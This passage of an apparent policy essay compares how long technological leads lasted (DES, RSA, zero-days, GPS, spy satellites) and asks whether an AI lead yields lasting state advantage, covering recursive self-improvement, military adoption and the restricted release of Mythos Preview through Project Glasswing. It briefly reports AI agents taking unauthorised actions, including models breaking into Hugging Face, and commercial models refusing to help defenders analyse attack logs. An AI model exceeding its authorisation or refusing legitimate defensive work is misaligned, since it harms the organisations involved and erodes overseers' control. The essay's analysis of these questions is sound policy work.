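The attacker can therefore follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key. Some differences appear in the output more often than others, and the attacker can gradually work out the key from these patterns. IBM chose the lookup tables inside DES so that no pattern was likely to persist through all 16 rounds of scrambling. Breaking DES this way takes more than 10¹⁴ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

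Outside researchers discovered the attack in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher, and in 1990 Sean Murphy published the method, soon followed by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir. IBM's lead lasted 14 to 16 years. The NSA's may have been longer, since Coppersmith doesn't say when the agency first learned of the attack. Knowing about the attack helped IBM design a stronger cipher. The NSA may have used it to read foreign messages, but no example is public.

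Anyone could study DES's tables during those years, and outsiders worked out several of the design rules from them. Many people suspected that the tables hid a deliberate weakness. Biham and Shamir note in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Coppersmith did not tell them what IBM had known until shortly before their book went to press.

GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had a much shorter lead in public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces were struggling to manage huge numbers of keys. In January 1970 he proved that public-key cryptography was possible in principle, about six years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly proposed the idea. His colleague Clifford Cocks wrote up a practical method in November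 1973. Less than three and a half years later, in April 1977, three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method, now called RSA.

Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up a second method in August 1976, three months before Diffie and Hellman published a nearly identical one. He had thought of it well before then, so his real lead was longer.

GCHQ did not officially disclose any of this until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. By then its lead had been over for two decades. Ellis deliberately leaves out any uses of the work, so it is unclear what GCHQ gained. The public researchers also invented a type of public-key cipher that GCHQ had not thought of, though the cipher proved weak.

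### Software vulnerabilities

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw with no public fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied 207 exploits that belonged to one anonymous research group and dated from 2002 to 2016. Some of the group's researchers had worked for states, and states used many of its products.

Three analysts searched databases and mailing lists for signs that each flaw had become public. Ablon and Bogart used the exploits with good enough dates to estimate that an exploit lasts an average of 6.9 years after the group finds the flaw (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 8.8 years). A quarter last about 18 months or less, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. The group took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so it usually had years to use one.

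In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years, and Ablon and Bogart warn that people can make rediscovery look rare or common by choosing the period. At 5.76% a year, a holder of 20 flaws has about a 70% chance of losing at least one within a year (1 − 0.9424²⁰), assuming each rediscovery is independent.

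These figures cover only one group's collection and measure overlap with what the public found, whereas an intelligence agency would most like to know what its rivals have found and kept secret. Logan Brown, whose company sells zero-days, put their average life closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. The exploits the anonymous group bought from outsiders lasted a similar 1.4 years on average, so perhaps the group's own discoveries were unusually hard to find.

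Exploits can also leak. Former officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix. On 12 May the WannaCry malware used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. England's health service cancelled thousands of appointments, and the British government later estimated that the attack cost the service £92 million. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for the attack.

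EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when WannaCry spread. WannaCry harmed people who had not installed Microsoft's fix, including some whose versions of Windows were so old that Microsoft had not at first offered one. The NSA's advantage ended in the spring of 2017, but the damage to others continued long afterwards.

The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such flaws. The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw submits it to a board of officials from several departments. They weigh its value for spying, policing or military operations against the danger to everyone who uses the software, and consider how likely others are to find it. If they can't agree, they vote. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret. The process has exceptions, including some flaws that the government has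 promised a foreign partner or private seller to keep secret.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if software flaws last long and are rarely rediscovered, a review board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose the ones the NSA holds. That reasoning leaves out theft. EternalBlue was stolen from the NSA and caused harm without anyone having to rediscover it, so a low rediscovery rate is not enough to make a stockpile safe.

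### GPS

The US military disclosed the existence of GPS, its satellite navigation system, but gave the public a less accurate signal. From 1990 it added deliberate errors to that signal, a practice called Selective Availability. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the accuracy as about 100 metres for civilians and 21 metres for the military. Without the added errors, civilians would have had accuracy of about 30 metres.

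Civilians soon found a way around this. A receiver at a known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to other receivers nearby. By 1995, commercial services using this technique were accurate to about one metre, better than the military's own uncorrected signal. The Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration were building similar services, so the US government was funding ways around its own restriction.

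The Pentagon argued that most enemies would use the ordinary signal because it was easier, and that US forces could jam or destroy the correction stations. The National Research Council replied that an enemy could set up a station in less than an hour and that US forces would struggle to find it. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *The Global Positioning System*, found that the added errors made little difference to the accuracy of short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. They were more concerned about the correction services, which an enemy might use to develop accurate weapons within 12 to 18 months.

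The errors also hampered American troops. During the Gulf War the Pentagon switched the errors off because many soldiers relied on commercial receivers they had bought themselves or received from their families, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

In 1995 the National Research Council recommended immediately removing the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal. The military would keep its separate encrypted signal and could jam the civilian one in a war zone. President Clinton promised in 1996 to remove the errors by 2006, and did so in May 2000. He cited the benefits to civilian users and, based on threat assessments, expected minimal harm to national security (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). By then the United States had also shown that it could deny the signal to a single region. In 2007 it decided to buy its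 next generation of satellites without the ability to add the errors, according to the government's page *Selective Availability*.

The restriction lasted ten years, with interruptions. The military's lead over anyone willing to pay for corrections had ended by about halfway through.

### Satellite images

By the mid-1960s the best American spy satellites could make out objects less than a metre across. The first commercial satellite with similar resolution, Ikonos, went into orbit in 1999. For more than 30 years, the US government could count Soviet missiles and check compliance with arms agreements using pictures far sharper than any the public could buy.

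Congress opened the way for commercial imaging satellites in 1992, when France was already selling satellite images and Russia was starting to. The government still used the companies' licences to limit how sharp their images could be. GeoEye-1, launched in 2008, could show details as small as 41 centimetres, but its owner had to blur the images to 50 centimetres for most customers. In 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to let an American company sell images as sharp as 25 centimetres. Since 2020 the rules have depended largely on what foreign competitors offer, because limiting American companies achieves little if customers can buy the same images elsewhere.

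Spies and politicians have revealed some of what US government satellites can do. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the Soviet Union the manual for the KH-11, a type of satellite that had first flown only in December 1976. In 2019 President Trump posted a satellite photograph of an Iranian launch site. Outside analysts used the photograph to identify the satellite that had taken it, and estimated that the satellite could make out details as small as about 10 centimetres.

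### Would the same things end a lead in AI?

| Lead | Length | Independent discovery | Pressure from customers | Theft or leaks | Did use reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 14–16 years | Ended the lead | Little | None known | Partly, through DES's tables |
| RSA-type cryptography | 3.4 years | Ended the lead | Little | None known | No known case |
| Zero-day exploits | 6.9 years on average in one sample | About 6% a year | Some, for safer software | Ended the EternalBlue lead | Yes, if a victim captures the code |
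| Accurate GPS | 5–10 years | Others found a way around it | Strong | Not needed | Not a secret |
| Sharp satellite images | Over 30 years | Companies and other states built satellites | Strong | Revealed details to the Soviet Union | Yes, if officials publish an image |

The cost of a technology seems to affect how soon others discover it independently. Public-key cryptography took a few clever people and hardly any equipment, whereas spy satellites were very expensive, and the lead in them lasted longest. Frontier models are expensive too, but the few companies that can afford to train them work on similar ideas at the same time. Training methods are more like cryptography, since researchers who leave a company can take the methods with them.

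AI may also make zero-days shorter-lived than they were between 2002 and 2016. If many groups run similar models over the same software, they will probably find many of the same flaws.

**Pressure from customers** is the biggest difference between AI and earlier technologies, because companies rather than states now lead. With GPS and satellite images, a government owned the better technology and companies had to ask for it. AI developers own their models and lose revenue when they hold one back.

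A company can nevertheless keep a secret for a government, as IBM did. IBM lost little by staying silent, because it was selling a cipher and the secret was a way of attacking ciphers. An AI developer could similarly sell a model for years without disclosing its training method. It might even keep the whole model secret if it could earn more by using the model than by selling it.

Stealing a model's weights would be like stealing EternalBlue. A thief with enough chips could run the model immediately, whereas having the manual for the KH-11 satellite didn't enable the Soviet Union to launch one. The owner would also still have its copy and might not notice the theft.

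When a company sells access to a model, rivals can learn from it by training on its answers. An agency that uses a private model only to read documents shows outsiders almost nothing. An attack may expose the tools used in it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Chinese hackers had used versions of some NSA tools a year before the Shadow Brokers leak, possibly after capturing them in an attack. But a victim who captures an exploit written by an AI model doesn't get the model, which can write another.

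### The secrets missing from the record

These cases are a poor sample of secrets in general because all of them became known. Ellis writes that agencies normally reveal old cryptographic work only once it is clear that secrecy has no further benefit. Secrets that are still useful are therefore missing from the sample, so an average of the known cases probably understates how long secrets last.

Suppose agencies acquire many secrets in the same year, and half last 5 years while the other half last 60, so the true average is 32.5 years. A historian looking back after 30 years can see only the secrets that have ended, and calculates an average of 5 years.

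Ablon and Bogart could partly correct for this because their list included exploits that were still secret, and they could count each of those as lasting at least until the study. But they did not receive 20 to 30 others that were operationally sensitive, and those may have been among the most durable. Outsiders have no such list of state secrets or of AI developers' unreleased models, so estimates of how far open-weight models lag leave out the unreleased ones.

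Some short leads are also missing from the record, because an agency has little reason to announce that it was briefly ahead and gained nothing from it. If GCHQ had never disclosed its work, Diffie, Hellman and the MIT researchers would count as the first inventors, and nobody outside the agency would know it had been ahead.

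## Does a lead in AI become a lasting advantage over other states?

America's lead in spy satellites lasted more than 30 years, but it never let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. Some writers expect more from a lead in AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. A state gets models that its rivals lack.
2. It can use those models at scale.
3. Using them brings gains before the rivals catch up.
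4. The gains are hard to reverse.

The argument fails if any of these premises is false. If four premises each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true. In practice the premises are linked, because very fast progress in AI would make most of them more likely.

### The case for a decisive lead

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all rivals. Whether any project gains one depends largely on how far the leader is ahead of the next project and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A leader six months ahead would finish a one-week transition before anyone else started, but many projects would go through a 20-year transition together.

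The leader must also be willing and able to use its advantage. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not impose its will on the Soviet Union.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describe how advanced AI might suddenly give one state a "wonder weapon" that decides a conflict. Their example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in enemy networks that a first cyber strike leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in kind. The lead would only have to last as long as the attack. Mitre and Predd want governments to prepare for this possibility, but they don't predict it, and they note that new technologies have rarely produced such weapons.

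Neither argument explains how a state's lead of a few months would grow much larger. One explanation is that AI can do AI research, so better models help the leader build the next model sooner, and the one after that sooner still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that such an acceleration could turn even small gaps in technical skill between developers into large gaps in power, between states as well as companies.

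MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the argument to technology in general. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century of progress in less than a decade. Mathematics and computing would speed up most, and fields that depend on slow experiments least. A state that started a year ahead could then have weapons that its rivals would otherwise not have faced for another decade.

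### How far ahead is any state now?

American companies have the best models, but their lead over Chinese companies is small when measured by what users prefer. In the Arena ranking, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the March scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's best model, 1,449 for Alibaba's and 1,424 for DeepSeek's. The 54-point gap between Anthropic and Alibaba means voters would choose Anthropic's answer over Alibaba's about 58% of the time.

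The gap is wider on difficult cyber tasks, where open-weight models trail by several months. It could also be larger or smaller than public models suggest, because Chinese companies have models that outsiders haven't seen. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that Michael Sulmeyer, a former US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, thinks China "may be closer to developing its own Mythos" than many American policymakers hope.

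The United States probably has AI models its rivals lack, for some months at a time. But companies hold this lead, and the government shares in it only as far as they cooperate or it can compel them to.

### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The most detailed published measurements come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success in this test, and the models are much weaker at choosing goals.

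Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next, and another Claude judged whether their idea was better than the researcher's. Mythos Preview's idea was better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic had picked moments when researchers went wrong, the result shows that the models are improving but not that they have better judgement than the researchers.

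Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a brief instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

None of this shows how much faster better models arrive. In a March survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, points out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. It also thinks AI research could speed up a lot before AI can do all of it.

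METR then made its own estimate, after working with Anthropic's unreleased data and interviewing its staff from August to October. It found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to account for other uncertainties. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though that share is also very uncertain.

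This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is real, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also warned that its index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

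### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubling of speed could be a single step. For a lead to keep growing by itself, each improvement has to make the next one come faster even without more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out when that happens. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, and get a condition that amounts to

*r* × *p* × 6.5 > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort, and *p* is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more ECI point. The number 6.5 comes from past data on how ECI scores rise with training compute.

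Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. The condition then holds if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index, and seven 15% increases nearly triple research productivity. Better AI would then supply the extra research effort that used to come from hiring people and buying chips.

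Cunningham and colleagues estimate the true value of *p* by assuming the staff survey is accurate. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between early 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain in productivity works out to 9% a point, which is below the threshold. By this estimate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The feedback would enlarge a lead but would not make it grow without end.

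The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. But if Anthropic's staff have become only twice as productive, *p* is about 4%, which is below both thresholds. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

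The effect could also weaken over time. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips doesn't grow when AI produces a hundred times as many ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve, because adding agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste.

Even a one-time doubling of the speed of AI progress can change a lead, depending on how soon the follower gets the same boost. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and then doubles its speed, while the follower continues as before. A year later, the follower needs 18 months to reach the leader's current level. If the follower also doubles its speed after six months, it is again only six months behind at the end of the year. But the gap between their models' capabilities has doubled, because each month now brings twice as much progress.

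### From a better model to a stronger military

An army does most of its work with AI after it gets the model. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security website, calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for military purposes because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The article cites no study for this, but research on earlier technologies supports the general point.

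Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how far the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Britain developed the first aircraft carriers, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using them better. A frontier model costs much less than a carrier. Reorganising to use the model is harder than paying for it, because commanders have to decide who may act on its answers, what data it may be given and which jobs no longer need doing by hand.

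Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He finds that countries gained most from technologies with many uses, such as electricity, by spreading them through ordinary industries. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States became the leading economy because it had many engineers who could put new machinery to use everywhere. If AI follows this pattern, the winner will be the country that uses it most widely, and the process will take decades. The Cipher Brief cites a ranking that puts the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28%, compared with 61% in Singapore. That is a crude measure, since it includes uses that don't make the economy more productive, such as asking a chatbot for recipes.

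*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Andrea and Mauro Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons are harder to copy than earlier ones. Before the First World War, Germany could build battleships to rival Britain's within a few years. A modern fighter aircraft combines so many parts and so much software that a rival can steal the plans and still fail to build an equal one, because the plans don't contain the makers' experience. This supports arguments both for and against a lasting advantage from AI. A state with a better model still has the long job of fitting it into its radars, radios and weapons. Once it has done so, a rival can't reproduce that work just by copying the model.

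The Pentagon faces several obstacles of this kind. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that troops trust. The programmes need clean data, secure computers and clear rules on who is accountable. Many systems also need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

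### What armed forces have gained so far

In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied a US Army corps that used the Maven Smart System to choose targets. About 20 soldiers could do work that had taken more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison is between exercises and a war two decades earlier, and much of the reduction in staff came from putting all the data in one place. The corps also needed years of repeated exercises to reach this level, as Horowitz would expect.

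In Ukraine, soldiers use drones with software that takes over for the final approach, when jamming often cuts the pilot's connection. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. The gain comes from small programs on cheap chips, not from access to a frontier model, and Russia has such programs too.

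Officials make much broader claims. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 annual threat assessment states that AI has influenced targeting and streamlined decisions in recent conflicts, but does not show by how much. After the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to have useful talks about AI because the United States was ahead. He may be right, but China also has its own reasons to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

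### Unreliable agents

In 2026, agents from several developers took actions that people had not authorised. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after its models broke into another company's systems.

An army has more to fear than most customers from an AI agent that goes beyond its orders. In an enemy network, the agent might damage a hospital or reveal an operation, and the enemy might take the mistake for a deliberate attack. Klare cites such behaviour as one reason the Trump administration became more cautious about AI in June. NSPM-11, the memorandum that told agencies to adopt AI faster, also required rigorous testing.

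Testing takes time and has to be repeated for every new model. Elbaum, who wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, concedes that its current tests can't keep up with updates. The state with the newest models encounters new kinds of failure first, and states behind it can learn from its accidents. A government that cares less about accidents could skip some of the testing and get ahead for a while, but it would risk a serious failure in a war.

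### Can a state gain enough in time?

Slow adoption doesn't cancel a lead if the rival is just as slow. Suppose a rival gets an equal model *L* months later, and the two armed forces need *R* months (the rival) and *O* months (our own) to put it to use. Then our forces are using it

*L* + *R* − *O* months

before the rival's. If the rival is six months behind and both need two years, our forces still have a six-month lead. If the rival needs only one year, it is ahead by six months even though its model arrived later. The Cipher Brief is therefore wrong to call a short lead meaningless in itself. But a few months' difference in adoption times can easily outweigh it, as Estes also points out.

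Elbaum proposes to lengthen the lead by placing Pentagon liaisons inside the developers. The liaisons would learn what a model can do months before its release, adding to the period of exclusive use that he wants the Pentagon to pay for. He notes that developers release a new model every four to six months, so by the time a rival has copied one, the Pentagon could be starting on the next. Renewing the lead this way would help in spying but wouldn't produce a final victory, because the rival would keep improving too.

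How long a gain lasts depends on what the state does with its lead in AI. If it steals a submarine design, it still has the design after its rival catches up in AI. Secret access to a network lasts until somebody finds it. A destroyed factory may take years to replace, and a conquered country may never recover its independence.

A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require much more. As long as the weaker side has a few missile submarines that can survive an attack, it can threaten to destroy the leader's cities. The leader would have to find all of the submarines, disable their communications or build a near-perfect missile defence. A century of progress in a decade might make this possible, but the known military gains from AI so far are much smaller.

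### How rivals may respond

A rival's easiest response is to imitate the leader through distillation, hiring or theft. This shortens the lead without violence, so a rival that thinks it can catch up soon has little reason to risk anything more aggressive.

A rival can also sabotage the leader's work. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will act to stop any one of them from building AI that could dominate the rest. They expect states to start by spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally bomb them. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back because it knows that others would sabotage an attempt to get far ahead. They think this could keep the peace, and they recommend that states make the order of escalation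 clear in advance.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would recognise. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that under this scheme a state would have to attack first, to stop something that hasn't happened yet. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals may not be able to tell how close a project is to superintelligence, so they could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

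Sabotage may also only delay a rival, because a developer can keep copies of its weights in many places. Some attempts have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq went from a hesitant nuclear programme to a determined secret one.

The most dangerous response to a rival's lead is to start a war before the lead grows. A state that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to fight this year, even if it only wants to keep what it has. An open attack on American or Chinese data centres could start such a war.

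A rival decides whether to launch a preventive attack based on what it believes, so the leader can be in danger even if its lead is small. Suppose a rival expects to suffer 5 units of harm if it attacks and 100 if it falls under the leader's control. If attacking would reliably prevent that control, it is worthwhile when the chance of falling under control is above 5%. The true chance may be 2%, but if secrecy means the rival has to guess and it estimates 10%, it will attack.

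Secrecy often pushes such guesses upwards. Military planners tend to prepare for the worst case that the evidence allows, and with less evidence they can rule out fewer bad cases. Governments and companies also talk about their successes more than their failures. A Chinese analyst who heard Senator Warner's claim about Mythos and America's classified systems would have had good reason for alarm, and the more limited account came only later. Similarly, anyone can read the estimate that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, but outsiders can't see the evidence needed to check it.

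The same thing happened with missiles. Around 1960, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because it hid its missiles and its leader boasted about them. Satellite photographs helped correct this belief, and by September 1961 US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers.

Complete secrecy about a lead can make an attack less likely, since a rival that doesn't know about the lead has no reason to attack. The danger is greatest when rivals hear rumours of a lead but don't know the details. Fast progress would increase the danger, because leaders would have less time to check the rumours. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

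### Cyber operations, intelligence and conventional war

The four premises fare differently in each kind of work.

| | Models that rivals lack? | Use at scale? | Gains in time? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Yes, for some months | Yes, if the agency has enough chips | Yes, for a quick attack or repair | Sometimes |
| Intelligence analysis | Yes, but older models may do | Partly | Plausible but unmeasured | Secrets stay known but go out of date |
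| Conventional war | Yes, but they often aren't needed | Slowly | Doubtful | Yes, after a victory |

The argument that a lead in AI becomes a lasting advantage fits **cyber operations** best. The work already takes place on computers, a small team can direct many copies of a model, and the best models can take over weakly defended test networks. A lead of a few months may be enough to enter a rival's systems. But people still limit how fast a defender can benefit. In the first weeks of Anthropic's programme for defenders, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and fixing them quickly enough became the hard part. A wonder weapon of the kind Mitre and Predd describe would have to work against the best-defended networks simultaneously, and public tests don't show that any model can do this.

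In **intelligence analysis**, a model can read far more intercepted messages than a staff of analysts can. An agency with plenty of chips might get most of this benefit from a model that its rivals also have, so its own archive and sources matter more than a few months' lead. Analysts also have to check the model's output, and a confident mistake about an enemy's plans could do more harm than a missed message. This intelligence can shape a negotiation or a battle, but a rival that discovers that its messages are being read can change its codes and plans.

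**Conventional war** depends most on things that AI doesn't supply quickly, such as ammunition, trained crews and factories. Planners can use a frontier model to organise supplies or choose targets, which could make a real difference between two armies over several years. For now, the clearest battlefield gain from AI comes from cheap drone software, which both sides in Ukraine have. The case for a lasting advantage would be much stronger if AI could design and build weapons faster than people can. The leading state would still need factories as well as the model, and its rivals could see them being built.

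## Does restricted release protect those who are left without the model?

In cyber security, early access to a stronger model can help defenders as well as attackers. Some AI developers now give their strongest models first to organisations that can repair widely used software, and withhold them from everyone else. People without the model benefit if the repairs reach them before attackers get equally capable tools. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic's large trial of this idea, the chosen organisations found flaws much faster than anyone fixed them.

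### Choosing who gets a model first

Differential access means releasing a model so that defenders gain more from its cyber abilities than attackers do. A developer can offer a weak model to everyone and encourage defenders to use it. With a stronger model, the developer would check who its users are and unlock some functions only for people it trusts. It would give only a few defenders access to the most dangerous models.

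The developer would choose among defenders by considering how many people depend on each organisation and whether it can use the model safely. Makers of operating systems do well on both counts. A power company is just as important but may have nobody who can run the model. Independent researchers often have the skill, but there are too many of them to supervise closely, so they would probably be among the first to lose access if a new model proved much more dangerous.

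The table shows four possible schemes.

| Scheme | Who gets in | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Support for infrastructure suppliers | Many start-ups and established firms that make security products for industries such as energy | Early access and higher usage limits |
| Authorised researchers | Many independent and academic researchers, after identity checks | Functions that the public model blocks, such as writing a sample attack |
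| Rapid response group | A small number of major software and security companies | A strong model for finding and fixing flaws, ideally before a product goes on sale |
| Attack testing as a service | Almost nobody directly | The model's owner attacks a client's systems and reports the weaknesses |

Restricted release could fail to protect those left without the model. A foreign intelligence agency that can't get the model from its developer may steal it or build its own, but a local hospital can do neither. The hospital would then face attackers whose tools are at least as good as the restricted model, and would have nothing comparable to defend itself with.

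In a similar case in July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model with reduced safeguards when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Commey, Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with their own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Nobody measured how long the refusals delayed them, and the incident doesn't show that a public release of OpenAI's model would have prevented the break-in. Hugging Face recommended that commercial services keep their safeguards and that organisations have their own vetted model ready for emergencies.

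### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic announced Glasswing and Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. According to Fortune (2026), roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

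On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from industries such as power, water and healthcare, bringing the total to about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency also received access.

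The main results come from Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in one version of Firefox. The partners made these counts themselves, and Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 they had fixed.

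More information is available about a separate effort in which Anthropic used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and use.

| Open-source flaws, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws of any severity that the model reported | 23,019 |
| Flaws that the model rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
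| Checked flaws that were real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Serious flaws that maintainers had fixed | 75 |

The model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software, assuming the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones. Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. Maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, or 6%, had been fixed.

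The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there is "something fishy about the data" and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it instead of releasing details. Some of the shortfall has ordinary causes. Many reports were only weeks old, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many maintainers had more reports than they could handle. Anthropic also has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them. It has promised more information once users have the fixes, and outsiders can't settle Schneier's doubts until then.

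Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that it is, because the company found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had with the older Claude Opus 4.6. But that wasn't a controlled test, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Mythos has a much clearer lead in turning flaws into working attacks. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, excluded defenders can do much of the same work with a public model. In three weeks, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws. They were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to do it.

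### OpenAI's programmes and Anthropic's new tiers

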